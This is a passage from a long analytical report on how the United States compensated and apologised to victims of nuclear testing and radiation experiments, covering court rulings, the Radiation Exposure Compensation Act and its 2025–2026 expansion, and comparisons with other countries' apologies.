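The government was also immune from the claims of uranium miners, many of them Navajo, who dug the ore for its bombs. From 1950 the Public Health Service studied the miners' health but agreed with the mine owners, whose permission it needed to enter, not to warn the miners that radiation in the mines could cause lung cancer. In *Begay v. United States* the miners and their families lost at trial in 1984 and on appeal in 1985. The courts treated the agreement as a policy choice for which the government could not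 be sued.

Some victims sued the contractors that helped to run the tests, such as the University of California, which managed Los Alamos. In October 1984, five months after Jenkins's ruling, Congress turned such suits into suits against the United States. Judge Anderson's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the far western states, upheld the substitution in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987). The contractors had no sovereign immunity, but the government did, and it was immune from these claims under *Feres* and the discretionary function exception.

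### The Cincinnati patients

The families of Eugene Saenger's cancer patients sued him and his colleagues personally for violating the patients' constitutional rights, so the government's own immunity did not apply. Officials sued this way can still claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time.

In January 1995 Judge Sandra Beckwith, of the federal court in southern Ohio, refused to dismiss the case. She held that if the families' allegations were true, the doctors had violated the patients' right to bodily integrity and should have known it. She cited the Nuremberg Code. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the families settled before trial.

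Few other radiation victims could have done the same. Such a constitutional claim requires more than carelessness, and the AEC's staff, unlike the doctors, had not picked out individuals to expose. Soldiers could not bring such a claim at all. In 1987 the Supreme Court barred James Stanley, a former army sergeant, from suing the people who had secretly given him LSD in an experiment, because the experiment had happened in the course of his service.

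### Whether silence was a policy choice

The best argument for immunity is that judges should not decide defence policy. Logan wrote that the government had openly weighed public safety against national security when it planned the tests, and that courts had no place questioning that balance afterwards. Judges know less about military threats than officials do and cannot be voted out. McKay accepted that even the information programme involved policy, since someone had to decide how to inform people without frightening them and how to use a limited number of monitors.

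A court can hold the government responsible for failing to warn a farmer about contaminated milk without questioning the decision to test. Such a warning would not have delayed a test, and there is little sign that anyone considered giving one and decided against it. Compensation would not have stopped the tests either, and it would have spread the cost of the harm among the taxpayers for whose benefit the government ran them.

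Logan anticipated part of this reply. He held that it made no difference whether officials had chosen not to warn people or had overlooked the need to, because otherwise claimants could get round the exception by calling any bad policy a failure to consider some risk. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), asking only whether a decision could involve policy, even if the official had not thought about it. This prevents long arguments over officials' states of mind, but it also protects officials who never thought about the danger, even though there is no reason to respect their judgement.

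The rule also gives agencies a reason to keep their safety plans vague, because they can be liable if their staff break a specific instruction but not if they never issue one. Still, courts did not treat everything at the Nevada test site as policy. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit let a lawsuit by former workers there continue because the government had offered no evidence that the alleged negligence came from policy choices.

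Logan and McKay both pointed to Congress as the remaining source of help. This was realistic, since Congress had voted to compensate the Texas City victims in 1955, two years after they lost in *Dalehite*. But the fallout victims would have to persuade politicians instead of proving a legal right. Two of the *Allen* claimants' lawyers helped them. Stewart Udall, a former Secretary of the Interior who also represented the miners, campaigned for a compensation law. Wayne Owens won a seat in the House of Representatives in 1986 and sponsored the bill that became the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990.

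## The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act and its design

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in October 1990, three years after the Tenth Circuit overturned the nine awards in *Allen*. The Justice Department describes the Act as "partial restitution" in *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. The Act contains an apology, but its main purpose is to pay people without a trial.

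### Place, period and disease

Claimants apply to the Justice Department, which had defended the government against the ranchers and the cancer patients. Claimants have to show that they were in a listed place during a listed period and later had a listed disease. They do not have to estimate their dose, show that radiation caused the illness or accuse any official of negligence. These requirements resemble the basic facts listed in Judge Jenkins's opinion, but Jenkins let the government reply with evidence of another cause. Under RECA, the government can't defeat a claim by proving that the dose was tiny.

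For most diseases, the U.S. Congress at first required downwinders to have been near the Nevada site for at least two years between 21 January 1951 and 31 October 1958, or for all of July 1962, when the last atmospheric tests in Nevada took place. Until 2025, downwinders received $50,000, people who took part in a test on site received $75,000, and uranium workers received $100,000.

Anyone who accepts a payment gives up all other claims against the government and its contractors over the same exposure. By 1990 claimants lost very little by this, since the courts had already ruled that such claims could not succeed.

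### One downwinder's claim

Suppose a man was born in St George, Utah, in 1950, lived there until he was 18, and had colon cancer diagnosed in 2025. The rules in force in late 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026), a briefing by the office that does research for Congress. His claim would go like this:

- **Place and period.** He needs one year in a listed area between 21 January 1951 and 6 November 1962. The whole of Utah is on the list. If he can document that his home was in St George, officials presume that he was physically there.
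- **Disease.** Colon cancer is on the list if it is a primary cancer (one that did not spread from somewhere else) and began at least five years after his first exposure. His began more than 70 years after. He sends in medical records.
- **Decision.** An official in the department's Civil Division has 12 months from receiving the complete file. If the official misses the deadline, the claim succeeds automatically. If the official refuses it, the man has 60 days to appeal within the department, and after that he can go to a federal court.
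- **Payment.** He receives $100,000 free of income tax, less anything he has already had from a lawsuit over the same illness. A lawyer can take at most 2 percent, or $2,000, plus expenses.

If he had died, the full sum would go to his widow, provided they had been married for at least a year. If he left no widow, it would go to his children, then his parents, grandchildren or grandparents.

He would receive nothing under a probability-of-causation test. The average external dose around the Nevada site was 2.8 millisieverts. At an excess relative risk of 0.5 per sievert, that gives 0.5 × 0.0028, or 0.0014, which means a chance of about 0.14 percent that fallout caused his cancer. At 90 millisieverts, the highest dose in the area, the chance would be about 4 percent. Tripling the risk because he was a small child would raise these figures to about 0.4 and 12 percent. The calculation leaves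 out radiation from what he ate and drank, but the dose to his colon from those sources would have to be enormous to raise the chance to half.

The answer would be different for thyroid cancer. Utah children in Kerber's study received an average of 0.17 gray to the thyroid. On Ron's central estimate, that dose gives a probability of causation of about 57 percent, with 26 percent at the lower end of her confidence interval and 83 percent at the upper end. Whether he won would depend on which figure the official used. RECA pays him $100,000 for either cancer, although fallout is hundreds of times more likely to have caused the thyroid cancer.

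### Amendments, lapse and renewal

In 2000 Congress widened the Act to cover uranium millers and ore transporters as well as miners, and added more counties and diseases. The Justice Department's regulations applying these changes (2002) also stopped treating smokers differently from non-smokers and let people whose claims had failed file up to three times.

RECA was always temporary, and it closed to new claims on 10 June 2024. The Senate had voted in 2023 to extend it to more victims, but Republican leaders in the House refused to hold a vote because of the cost, according to Arms Control Today's *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*. For more than a year, downwinders who had just fallen ill could not apply for compensation under the program.

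Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, where factories had processed uranium for the first bombs, got the programme into President Trump's large tax and spending law of July 2025. That law passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 and the House by 218 to 214. It made these changes:

- Downwinders and test participants now get $100,000, the same as uranium workers.
- Downwinders need one year in the area for any listed disease. The area takes in all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, with parts of Nevada and Arizona. For New Mexico the period starts in September 1944, so it includes the Trinity test.
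- Uranium workers can count work up to the end of 1990. The old cut-off was 1971.
- People who lived for two years after 1 January 1949 in certain postal districts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska can claim for cancers presumed to come from Manhattan Project waste. They get $50,000 or their unreimbursed medical costs, whichever is more, and survivors get $25,000.

The Alaskan districts are there because of Amchitka Island, where the United States tested bombs underground long after the Manhattan Project had ended.

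The department will accept claims until 31 December 2027, and the fund that pays them closes a year later.

### Claims and approvals in 2026

The department at first advised people to wait for guidance, and in January 2026 it opened an online portal for waste claims. *Awards to Date 12/31/2025* (Justice Department, 2025) lists 7,085 claims received under the new law by the end of 2025. The Justice Department (2026) announced that by 17 November 2026 it had received more than 67,000 claims, approved more than 14,000 and awarded over $1 billion. Including the $2.7 billion awarded on older claims, it has awarded more than $3.7 billion since 1990.

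The table divides the claims by group. The figures for older claims come from the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 04/13/2026* (2026). The figures for new claims are the Congressional Research Service's totals for 24 August 2026 minus the figures for older claims.

| Group | Claims filed before July 2025 | Share approved, of those decided | Awarded on these claims | New claims by 24 August 2026 | New claims approved |
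|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | 32,627 | 84% | $1,367 million | 25,768 | 3,864 |
| Test participants | 9,775 | 59% | $422 million | 201 | 69 |
| Uranium workers | 14,679 | 65% | $951 million | 1,501 | 297 |
| People near Manhattan Project waste | None | None | None | 23,117 | 5,170 |
| All | 57,081 | 75% | $2,739 million | 50,587 | 9,400 |

A quarter of the older claims failed, although claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness. By August the department had refused only about 40 of the new claims. The share refused is likely to rise, because the department has probably dealt with the simplest files first.

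The bigger worry is that the department is approving claims too slowly. Between late August and mid-November it approved roughly 380 claims a week and received about 1,350. At that pace it would need until the middle of 2029 to approve the roughly 53,000 claims still waiting, but the fund closes at the end of 2028. The 12-month rule may force the department to work faster, but the 12 months start only when a file is complete.

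Uranium workers have been slow to apply. Cold War Patriots (2026), an organisation for former nuclear workers, counted 211 new claims from them by mid-January, although people had expected thousands. Uranium workers have more to gain than other claimants, since a successful claim also entitles them to $50,000 and their medical costs from a separate programme for nuclear workers.

### The 2026 bill

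On 17 August 2026 James Moylan, who represents Guam, introduced a bill to extend the programme. Its terms are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026):

- Claims would stay open until the end of 2042, and the fund until the end of 2043.
- Payments would rise to $150,000, and downwinders and waste claimants could also recover medical costs they had paid themselves. People who had already received less could apply for the difference.
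- Guam, Colorado, Montana and the rest of Nevada and Arizona would join the downwinder area. The waste scheme would reach parts of Washington State, Colorado, Ohio and Illinois.
- The disease lists would gain several cancers, including prostate, skin and cervical cancer.
- Soldiers who cleaned up Enewetak in the late 1970s, or the sites of two crashes of bombers carrying nuclear weapons, could claim.

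The bill would also move the end of the exposure period for downwinders from 1962 to 1992. This extension is the hardest part of the bill to justify by dose, because although some underground tests in Nevada leaked, someone who moved to Utah in 1980 received very little radiation from them.

In late August, AIP listed nine Democratic and two Republican cosponsors for the bill and no action on it since its introduction. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

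### Lines on a map

Fallout crossed the boundaries that the Act uses to decide who can claim. In Clark County, Nevada, the Act covers only a block of survey squares in the north-east. Someone who lived just inside the block can get $100,000, while someone who lived just outside it, under the same cloud, gets nothing. The 2025 law ended many such disputes by covering whole states, but the same problem now arises at state borders. Iodine from the tests reached milk across the whole country, and most Americans who drank it can't claim.

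The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2017) said that a National Research Council study commissioned by Congress did not support a larger downwinder area. It also objected to paying for uranium work after 1971, because by then the ore went mostly to commercial buyers and not to the government. In 2025 Congress nevertheless enlarged the area and extended payments to later uranium work. The objection to paying later miners is a good one if the payments are for harm done in making bombs, but a miner who worked from 1965 to 1975 breathed much the same air throughout.

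Any boundary will be arbitrary at its edge. The alternative is to estimate each person's dose, but as the thyroid example shows, that estimate may be uncertain by a factor of three even when the average dose is fairly well known. A map is easy to apply, and a family can tell before it files whether it qualifies.

### Lists of diseases

Because the Act pays people who have a disease on a list, it compensates many whom fallout did not harm. Everyone who lived in New Mexico for a year between 1944 and 1962 and later had a listed cancer can now claim, though the National Cancer Institute's projections imply that most of those cancers would have happened anyway. Adding prostate cancer to the list would greatly increase the number of such payments, because the disease is so common in older men.

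The lists also leave out people they should include. In KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program*, Tina Cordova, who founded a group for people downwind of Trinity, said that a friend with bone cancer and a sibling with kidney cancer do not qualify. Both diseases are on the list for people who lived near waste in Missouri, and it is hard to think of a medical reason why they should count there but not in New Mexico.

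The rule for leukaemia near the waste sites is even stranger. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, a claimant must have been over 20 when first exposed. Someone who developed leukaemia after growing up beside the waste would therefore get nothing, although children are more sensitive to radiation. The 1990 Act had a separate clause for downwinders exposed before the age of 21, and whoever drafted the waste provisions may have forgotten to include one.

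### Flat sums

The Act pays the family of a young mother who died the same $100,000 as a man of 80 who has recovered from thyroid cancer. France assesses each person's losses, which is fairer between claimants but slower, and a programme with 53,000 claims waiting could not assess them that way.

RECA payments do not rise with inflation. Prices in 2025 were nearly two and a half times their 1990 level, so the original $50,000 payment to downwinders would have had to rise to about $120,000 to keep its value. The increase that Congress presented as generous therefore left downwinders slightly worse off than the first claimants. The payment to uranium workers has been $100,000 since the program began.

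### Missing papers

A claimant must prove where someone lived up to 80 years ago and what illness a doctor diagnosed. Rural and Navajo families often lack these papers because a clinic has closed or thrown out its files, or because nobody wrote down an address. In New Mexico, the state's cancer registry can confirm a diagnosis without medical records, but the registry's records are complete only from 1973, according to Los Alamos County's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Information* (2026). Leukaemia is an early effect of radiation, so a child who died of it in 1955 is among the most likely victims of the Trinity test, yet that child's case is also among the hardest to document.

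The Act requires the department to take account of Native American law and custom as far as it can, and it lets tribal organisations represent claimants free of charge. Moylan's bill would also require officials to accept sworn statements about residence, work or illness from people other than the claimant, alongside any other evidence. This would help honest families but also make false claims easier. New Mexico's justice department has warned about organisations and lawyers who charge people for help with filing. Representative Gabe Vasquez, a cosponsor, says the 2027 deadline makes people desperate enough to pay them. A longer filing period would probably reduce that kind of fraud.

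### The cost

The Act lapsed in 2024 because of objections to its cost, and those objections are stronger now. The average award under the 2025 law is about $71,000. If the department approved every claim waiting in November 2026, it would pay out another $3.8 billion, more than it awarded on all claims from the programme's first 35 years. Moylan's bill would add to the cost by covering more people and diseases and allowing 15 years of new claims.

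The scheme is expensive mainly because it pays for so many cancers that fallout did not cause. Congress could cut the cost by requiring a minimum dose, as France did until this year, but it would then be refusing people based on estimates that the government's own poor monitoring made unreliable. It could also keep the present rules and pay each person less. Instead, in 2024 it stopped taking claims on a fixed date. This saved money by refusing people according to when they fell ill, which has nothing to do with how much radiation they received. Cancers from the tests of the 1950s can still appear in people who were children then.

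## What official apologies accomplish

Congress included an apology to downwinders and uranium miners in the 1990 compensation law. In 1995 President Clinton apologised for the radiation experiments. The most heavily exposed Marshall Islanders received far higher doses than most downwinders, but no American government has formally apologised to them.

### The parts of an apology

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology*, philosophers increasingly agree that a person apologising must admit that the act happened and was wrong, accept responsibility, express regret and undertake not to do it again. Kathleen Gill proposed much the same list in *The Moral Functions of an Apology* (2000), and many writers add an offer of repair.

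The philosopher Nick Smith is stricter, and in a 2008 book he set twelve conditions for a full apology. Among other things, the offender must identify each harm separately, name the moral principle behind it and treat the victim as someone entitled to argue back. In *Just Apologies*, Smith (2013) suggests starting with a few simple questions, such as whether the offender said specifically what she did and accepted blame instead of just expressing sympathy. Critics often accuse governments of failing to accept blame. In *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice*, Bennett (2026) cites Caribbean campaigners for slavery reparations who complain that European governments have offered only "statements of regret".

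It is hard to say what remorse would mean for a government. The sociologist Nicholas Tavuchis argued in *Mea Culpa* (1991) that the main task of an apology from one group to another is to put the facts on record, and that sorrow matters less. On a similar view in the encyclopedia, the test of a government's sincerity is what it does after apologising.

### Apologising for predecessors

One of Smith's conditions is that only the people who caused the harm can apologise for it. Most officials who ran the tests were dead or retired by the time anyone apologised. The usual answer is that a state outlives its officials and keeps their obligations, just as it repays money that an earlier government borrowed. Thompson (2009), in *Apology, historical obligations and the ethics of memory*, argues that citizens cooperate across generations, which gives them duties about the past as well as the future.

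Janna Thompson had earlier found a puzzle in such apologies, which she called the apology paradox. If I sincerely apologise for what my ancestors did, I must wish they had not done it. But if they had not, other couples would have met, and I would probably not exist. Most people are glad to exist, so they cannot sincerely wish the injustice away. Futility Closet's *The Apology Paradox* (2019) quotes her solution, which is that we regret owing our existence to the injustice and would prefer a world in which we existed without it.

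A reply in the same journal, *The apology paradox and the non-identity problem* (2002), compares this paradox with a puzzle about future people, in which a reckless policy also determines who is born and so seems to wrong nobody. It proposes that each judgement is made from a particular point in time, and that the paradox arises from judging one event from two points at once. A simpler reply is that a person can believe an act was wrong, and that nobody should have done it, without preferring the whole alternative history.

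The paradox has little force for nuclear testing because the tests are so recent. Clinton was born in 1946, before most of the experiments he apologised for. President Macron was born in 1977, three years after the last French atmospheric test, so his existence might conceivably depend on the tests, but nobody supposes he failed to apologise for that reason.

### What Congress apologised for in 1990

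The original text of the Act begins with findings in which Congress called the people exposed "unwitting participants" in the tests and wrote that the government had "involuntarily subjected" miners and downwinders to a higher risk of disease. Congress added that the United States should "assume responsibility for the harm". These admissions were important because officials had once described the downwinders as active participants.

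In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologized to uranium miners and people exposed to fallout for "the hardships they have endured". It did not mention that officials had falsely reassured people, or that the Public Health Service had agreed not to warn miners about lung cancer. It described the harm as "burdens they have borne for the Nation as a whole", words that could also be used to thank a wounded volunteer. Congress did not promise to end nuclear testing, and the United States continued underground tests in Nevada until 1992.

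The U.S. Congress's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Amendments of 2000* (2000) came closer to naming the wrong than the apology had ten years earlier. One finding, about uranium workers above ground, refers to "the failure of the Federal Government to warn" people of the hazards, but Congress did not add that failure to the apology.

The admissions about consent have since become weaker. The version of the Act that the Justice Department now applies replaces "unwitting participants" with "individuals who were exposed to radiation". The word "involuntarily" remains only in a garbled line with a stray editing instruction, which suggests that someone meant to delete it. Congress probably made the changes so that the findings would also cover test participants, not because it had changed its mind about the downwinders.

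The 1990 findings about fallout concerned the Nevada tests, but the current ones refer to "the Government's atmospheric nuclear tests" in general. Taken literally, the new wording extends Congress's apology to the Marshall Islanders, though another clause bars payment on claims covered by the 1986 settlement. Congress almost certainly did not intend to apologise to them this way, since its members have kept proposing a separate apology.

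### Clinton's speech of 3 October 1995

Clinton (1995), in *Remarks by President William J. Clinton*, was much more specific. He described the injection of 18 patients with plutonium and the exposure of poor cancer patients to radiation that could hardly have helped them. He said that some experiments were unethical even by the standards of their time, and that officials had kept them secret out of "the simple fear of embarrassment", which he called "wrong". He also said that the government had failed in its duty to tell the truth and protect citizens. He promised a system of relief, and on the same day he signed an order for agencies to review their research on people.

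Clinton's apology met nearly all the philosophers' conditions, but it covered a limited group. He addressed it to "those of our citizens who were subjected to these experiments", to their families and communities, and to the American people. The Marshallese whom Brookhaven's doctors had studied were not American citizens. He also said members of the armed forces had been test subjects, but the Advisory Committee had not classed most atomic veterans that way, so it was unclear how many of them he was apologising to.

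He blamed the government without naming any agency or official. The book page for Smith's 2008 study recommends suspicion of collective apologies that Smith thinks take the place of apologies by individual wrongdoers. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of Energy Fedrico Pena* (1997), a reporter asked whether anything would happen to doctors who had knowingly harmed patients. Tara O'Toole, an assistant energy secretary, replied that the Advisory Committee had found no such experiments. Her reply was wrong about the uranium injections at Rochester, where doctors had set out to cause the smallest kidney damage they could detect. Earlier in the briefing, she had announced a settlement for one of those patients.

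### How the people concerned responded

Few of the people concerned heard Clinton speak. He began at 11:07 a.m. on the day a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder. *How the OJ Simpson Verdict Overshadowed a Watershed Moment for Atomic Veterans* describes how the verdict dominated the news. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, survivors planned to meet the committee's members in Washington the following February, in what might be their last attempt to get a public hearing.

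The Los Angeles Times (1995) predicted in July that an apology and payments limited to certain experiments would "not satisfy the exposed miners, service people and their survivors".

Mary Jean Connell received a more personal apology. In 1946, when she was 24 and weighed 81 pounds because of an eating disorder, doctors at Rochester injected her with uranium without telling her. She found out about fifty years later. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. Apologizes To Victims Of Radiation Experiments* describes how Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary met her and the families of seven plutonium patients and apologised to them one by one. Connell, who had also received $400,000, said of O'Leary, "I think she's sincere and I'm glad she came." But she feared the government could do the same again, because "all the safeguards aren't in place yet".

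By March 1997 the government had settled with 17 patients or their families for about $6.5 million. One family did not want to take part in any compensation scheme, and officials could not trace another. The Advisory Committee had pointed to about fifty other people who might deserve payment. Officials said they could not identify all of them, because scientists publish results without naming their subjects. For these people the apology came without money, and some may never have learned that it concerned them.

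### No apology to the Marshall Islands

In the 1986 settlement the United States accepted responsibility for compensating the islanders but did not apologise. On 1 March 2022, the anniversary of Bravo, members of both houses of Congress proposed a formal apology. According to LegiList's *A joint resolution formally apologizing for the nuclear legacy*, Congress would recognise that testing and waste disposal had caused "irreparable material and intangible harm" and apologise for "the hardships they have endured", the phrase used in 1990. It would also promise to open a dialogue about the nuclear legacy.

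Senator Mazie Hirono, one of the sponsors, was blunter than the resolution itself, saying in Civil Beat's *Resolution Would Apologize To Marshall Islands For Nuclear Testing* that it drew attention to "what we did to the Marshallese". Uifa'atali Amata, who represents American Samoa, acknowledged in *Amata Cosponsors Resolution to Formally Apologize for U.S. Nuclear Legacy* (2022) that the United States could point to its settlement, but she still supported an apology. The House version had six cosponsors, one of them a Republican, and ProPublica's *H.J.RES.73* (2022) lists no major action after the day it was introduced. Representative Katie Porter tried again in September 2024, and Plural Policy's *HJRES 202* (2024) lists only the House's referral of her resolution to two committees.

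American officials still say that the United States has settled all claims. At the UN in October 2026, the deputy human rights chief, Awa Dabo, disputed this. She said that the settlement did not cover harm to future generations, harm to the environment or harm that has no price, according to Kleine Zeitung's *UNO fordert US-Entschädigungen für Marshallinsel-Atomtests*. HotNews.ro reported that Alson Kelen, who was displaced from Bikini and lost both parents to cancer, also appealed for a meaningful resolution. The UN report described a continuing stigma, with other islanders calling those exposed "poisoned people".

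### France, Britain, Australia and Kazakhstan

French leaders have moved from denial to partial admission. In 2016 President Hollande acknowledged in Tahiti that the tests had affected the environment and people's health. A 2019 law recognised Polynesia's "contribution" to France's nuclear deterrent. President Macron went further in July 2021, saying that France owed Polynesia a debt and that nobody could call the tests clean. But he also said that the military had not lied, and that they had taken risks whose size they did not know. This defence is hard to accept for the Centaure test, when the authorities had about two days to warn Tahiti and said nothing.

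| Part of an apology | Congress, 1990 | Clinton, 1995 | Macron, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Exposure without consent; nothing on false reassurance | Plutonium injections, cancer patients, secrecy | The tests were not clean |
| Blame | The nation should "assume responsibility" | The government failed in its duty | France owes a debt |
| Naming the wrong | No | Yes, by the standards of the time | In part, but no admission of lying |
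| Regret | An apology for "hardships" | A full apology | No apology |
| Repair | Fixed payments | Promise of relief, including compensation | Promise to open archives and speed up claims |
| No repetition | No | New rules for research | No explicit promise, though France had stopped testing in 1996 |

The French parliamentary inquiry of 2025 evidently thought Macron's words insufficient, because it recommended a formal request for forgiveness.

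Britain has given its nuclear test veterans a medal, which recognises their service but does not concede that anyone wronged them. The wording of the French and American laws is similar, with the French law referring to a contribution and the American law to burdens borne for the nation. When the British government announced the new panel in November 2026, the defence secretary would not say whether an apology might follow.

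Australia's 1985 royal commission did part of what an apology does by establishing the facts about the tests and condemning the officials' conduct. The country's later apology to its Aboriginal people was for forced assimilation, not the tests.

The Soviet Union, which carried out the tests, no longer exists, and Kazakhstan's government is in no position to apologise for tests it did not conduct. Russia, the obvious successor, took over the Soviet Union's UN seat and nuclear weapons but has not compensated Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan has turned to commemoration instead. In 2009 it persuaded the UN to make 29 August, the date of both the first Soviet test and the test site's closure, an international day against nuclear tests.

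### Cheap closure

Muldoon (2017) reports critics' charge that political apologies are at best empty gestures and at worst public relations. *Consigning Injustice to History with Political Apologies* describes a subtler fault, in which a government admits an injustice but treats it as finished while its effects continue. The United States treats the matter of the Marshall Islands as finished without having apologised.

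Sceptics also suspect that governments apologise only once it is legally safe. Congress apologised to downwinders in 1990, three years after the courts ruled that they could not sue. However, Clinton took some legal risk. He said that the Cincinnati patients could hardly have benefited while their families were still suing the doctors, and a central question in that case was whether the radiation was a treatment. Fear of lawsuits also cannot fully explain the silence towards the Marshall Islands, because American courts have been closed to the islanders since 2010. Officials may fear that an apology would strengthen the case for paying the Tribunal's $2.3 billion in awards.

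The cases do not clearly show whether money or an apology matters more. The Marshallese have received over $600 million by the American count and are still pressing for both money and recognition, so the lack of an apology may not be the main reason they continue. Connell received both money and an apology and was still uneasy. According to the encyclopedia, money without an apology can look like an attempt to buy forgiveness, and an apology without repair is hypocritical.

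The best defence of an official apology is that it can establish facts a government has denied. A widow then no longer has to persuade anyone that the experiments took place. This only works if the apology is specific, and the record can still be altered, as the changes to the 1990 findings show. An inquiry can also establish the facts without an apology, as Australia's royal commission did. But when a government's own officials issued the false reassurances, its retraction has an authority that an outside inquiry's findings do not.

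### Trust and later conduct

Clinton hoped that his apology would help restore confidence in the government, but there is little evidence either way. The encyclopedia, whose reading list ends in 2013, found no systematic studies of how official apologies affect the societies that receive them. Laboratory evidence is mixed. In a study by the psychologists Catherine Philpot and Matthew Hornsey (2008), volunteers read invented stories in which another group wronged their own. Those told that the other group had apologised thought it more remorseful but were no more willing to forgive it. People who learn that a doctor injected their mother with plutonium may not respond as these volunteers did to a story.

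An apology can be checked against what the government does afterwards. By 1997 Clinton had told agencies to propose rules for secret research on people. The rules would forbid researchers to waive informed consent and require them to tell subjects that the work was classified and who was paying for it. Agencies would publish the number of such experiments each year. Every board reviewing secret research would need at least one member from outside the government, and members who disagreed with an approval could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the president's science adviser. These measures addressed what had gone wrong in the 1940s, but they came from the Advisory Committee's recommendations, and Clinton could have adopted them without apologising.

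The administration also proposed easier terms for uranium miners, which Congress broadly adopted in 2000. Its record on openness was less consistent. Clinton promised that "we will no longer hide the truth from our citizens", but Physics Today reported that his administration had classified more documents than it declassified in its first two years. He had, however, just ordered the release of many records more than 25 years old.

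Congress's apology has been law since 1990, but it did not stop Congress from letting the compensation programme lapse in 2024.

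## Judging past risk-takers in hindsight

In his apology, Clinton said that some of the radiation experiments were unethical even by the standards of their own time. ACHRE, the committee whose report he received that day, called working out how to establish this "one of our most difficult tasks". Its members had to decide whether they could hold a doctor of 1945 to rules that most doctors accepted only later, and whether Americans in the 1990s agreed enough about ethics for a public body to judge anyone on their behalf.

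### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Extracts in the American Academy of Health Physics' *Professional Ethics* (1996) give the three kinds of standard that ACHRE used:

- Basic principles that apply to the past as much as to the present. There are six. People should not treat others as mere means, deceive them, or inflict harm or a risk of harm. They should promote welfare and prevent harm, treat people fairly and with equal respect, and respect their right to decide for themselves.
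- The policies of government agencies at the time. An agency that adopts a policy in effect promises to make reasonable efforts to follow it, and people who join the agency voluntarily take on that promise.
- The rules of professional ethics that were widely accepted at the time. Society lets professions regulate themselves, and in return their members must not use their special knowledge against the people they serve.

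Judging an agency by its own written policy, or a doctor by the rules of his own profession, requires no hindsight. The doctors who injected dying patients with uranium in the 1950s broke a condition the AEC had set in 1947. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Minutes of January 19-20, 1995* (1995), members agreed to apply the AEC's standards to other agencies' radiation research, because the AEC was the main sponsor of such work and its staff advised the others. That is less convincing, since an agency can't break a promise another agency made. The Pentagon's own 1953 policy is a sounder basis for judging the Cincinnati project.

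The six principles are easier to dispute. They can conflict, and ACHRE thought nobody could rank them in the abstract. A defender of nuclear testing could accept all six and still argue that preventing a war mattered more than asking permission. Baker (2017) examines the belief that all societies accept the same fundamental principles and traces it to the Nuremberg judges, who introduced it almost in passing. ACHRE's case requires only that Americans of the 1940s thought it wrong to trick a sick person into an experiment. Officials who feared embarrassment if the experiments became public evidently expected people to think so.

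Britain's inquiry into the infected blood that gave NHS patients HIV and hepatitis took a similar view. *The Value of Public Inquiries, Ethical Accountability, and Patient Voices* quotes advice to the inquiry that people who followed the norms of their day may still be open to challenge if they ignored more fundamental values.

Whether an act was wrong is a separate question from whether the person who did it deserves blame. In notes titled *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, the philosopher Gideon Rosen (1999) calls this "the crucial distinction in this area". A doctor who injected a patient with plutonium without asking her wronged her regardless of his training, but that training might reduce the blame he deserves. ACHRE found officials and investigators "blameworthy" for having no protections in research that could not benefit the subjects, and "less blameworthy" where there was reason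 to think the research might benefit them.

Those findings blame groups, but the members could not agree on whether to blame individuals, according to *The controversy over retrospective moral judgment* (Buchanan, 2017). Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who advised the committee, argued at the January meeting that a general verdict on institutions should not spare individuals from censure. Duncan Thomas, one of the members, compared the committee to a grand jury, which decides only whether there is a case to answer. Philip Russell replied that the public might well take its judgements as final. The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg thought laying out the facts might matter more than assigning blame. *Disagreement, Consensus, and Moral Integrity* describes a running dispute over how much evidence a moral conclusion needs. Caution was fair to people who had died and could not answer, but it favoured officials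 who had kept poor records, because they were the hardest to blame.

### When ignorance excuses

In *Judging the Past* (1996), Buchanan gives his own answers to people who excuse the doctors because of the culture they worked in, according to class notes on the article in Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation*. One excuse is that physicians of the 1940s honestly thought the risks were tiny. Buchanan replies that the committee found no factual mistake that would clear them, and that doctors wronged the plutonium patients even if the injections did no damage. Another excuse is that today's elaborate rules on informed consent came later. He replies that the doctors had hardly sought consent at all, so the later refinements don't matter.

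A harder case is a person who knows the facts but, because of his upbringing, doesn't see that his act is wrong. Rosen (2003) argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* that moral ignorance can excuse in the same way as factual ignorance. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman, 2011) sets out Rosen's reasoning. If Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee believing it is sugar, she is to blame only if she is to blame for her mistake. For that, she must have neglected sensible precautions, either knowing she should take them or because of some earlier act she knew was wrong. On this view, all blame traces back to an act the person knew was wrong. Rosen's example is an ancient slaveholder who lives when everyone thinks slavery is a misfortune and nobody has suggested that it is wrong. Rosen thinks he is blameless because he has ignored no arguments.

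In the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version of the coffee case, Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the powder is cyanide and stirs it in anyway. She doesn't know it is poison, but nobody would excuse her. So uncertainty alone is no excuse, though a false belief that the act is harmless or permissible may be. This applies to much of nuclear history. Reines wrote in 1947 that scientists could not yet say reliably whether testing at home was safe, and officials who went ahead on that basis were more like Alice than Anne.

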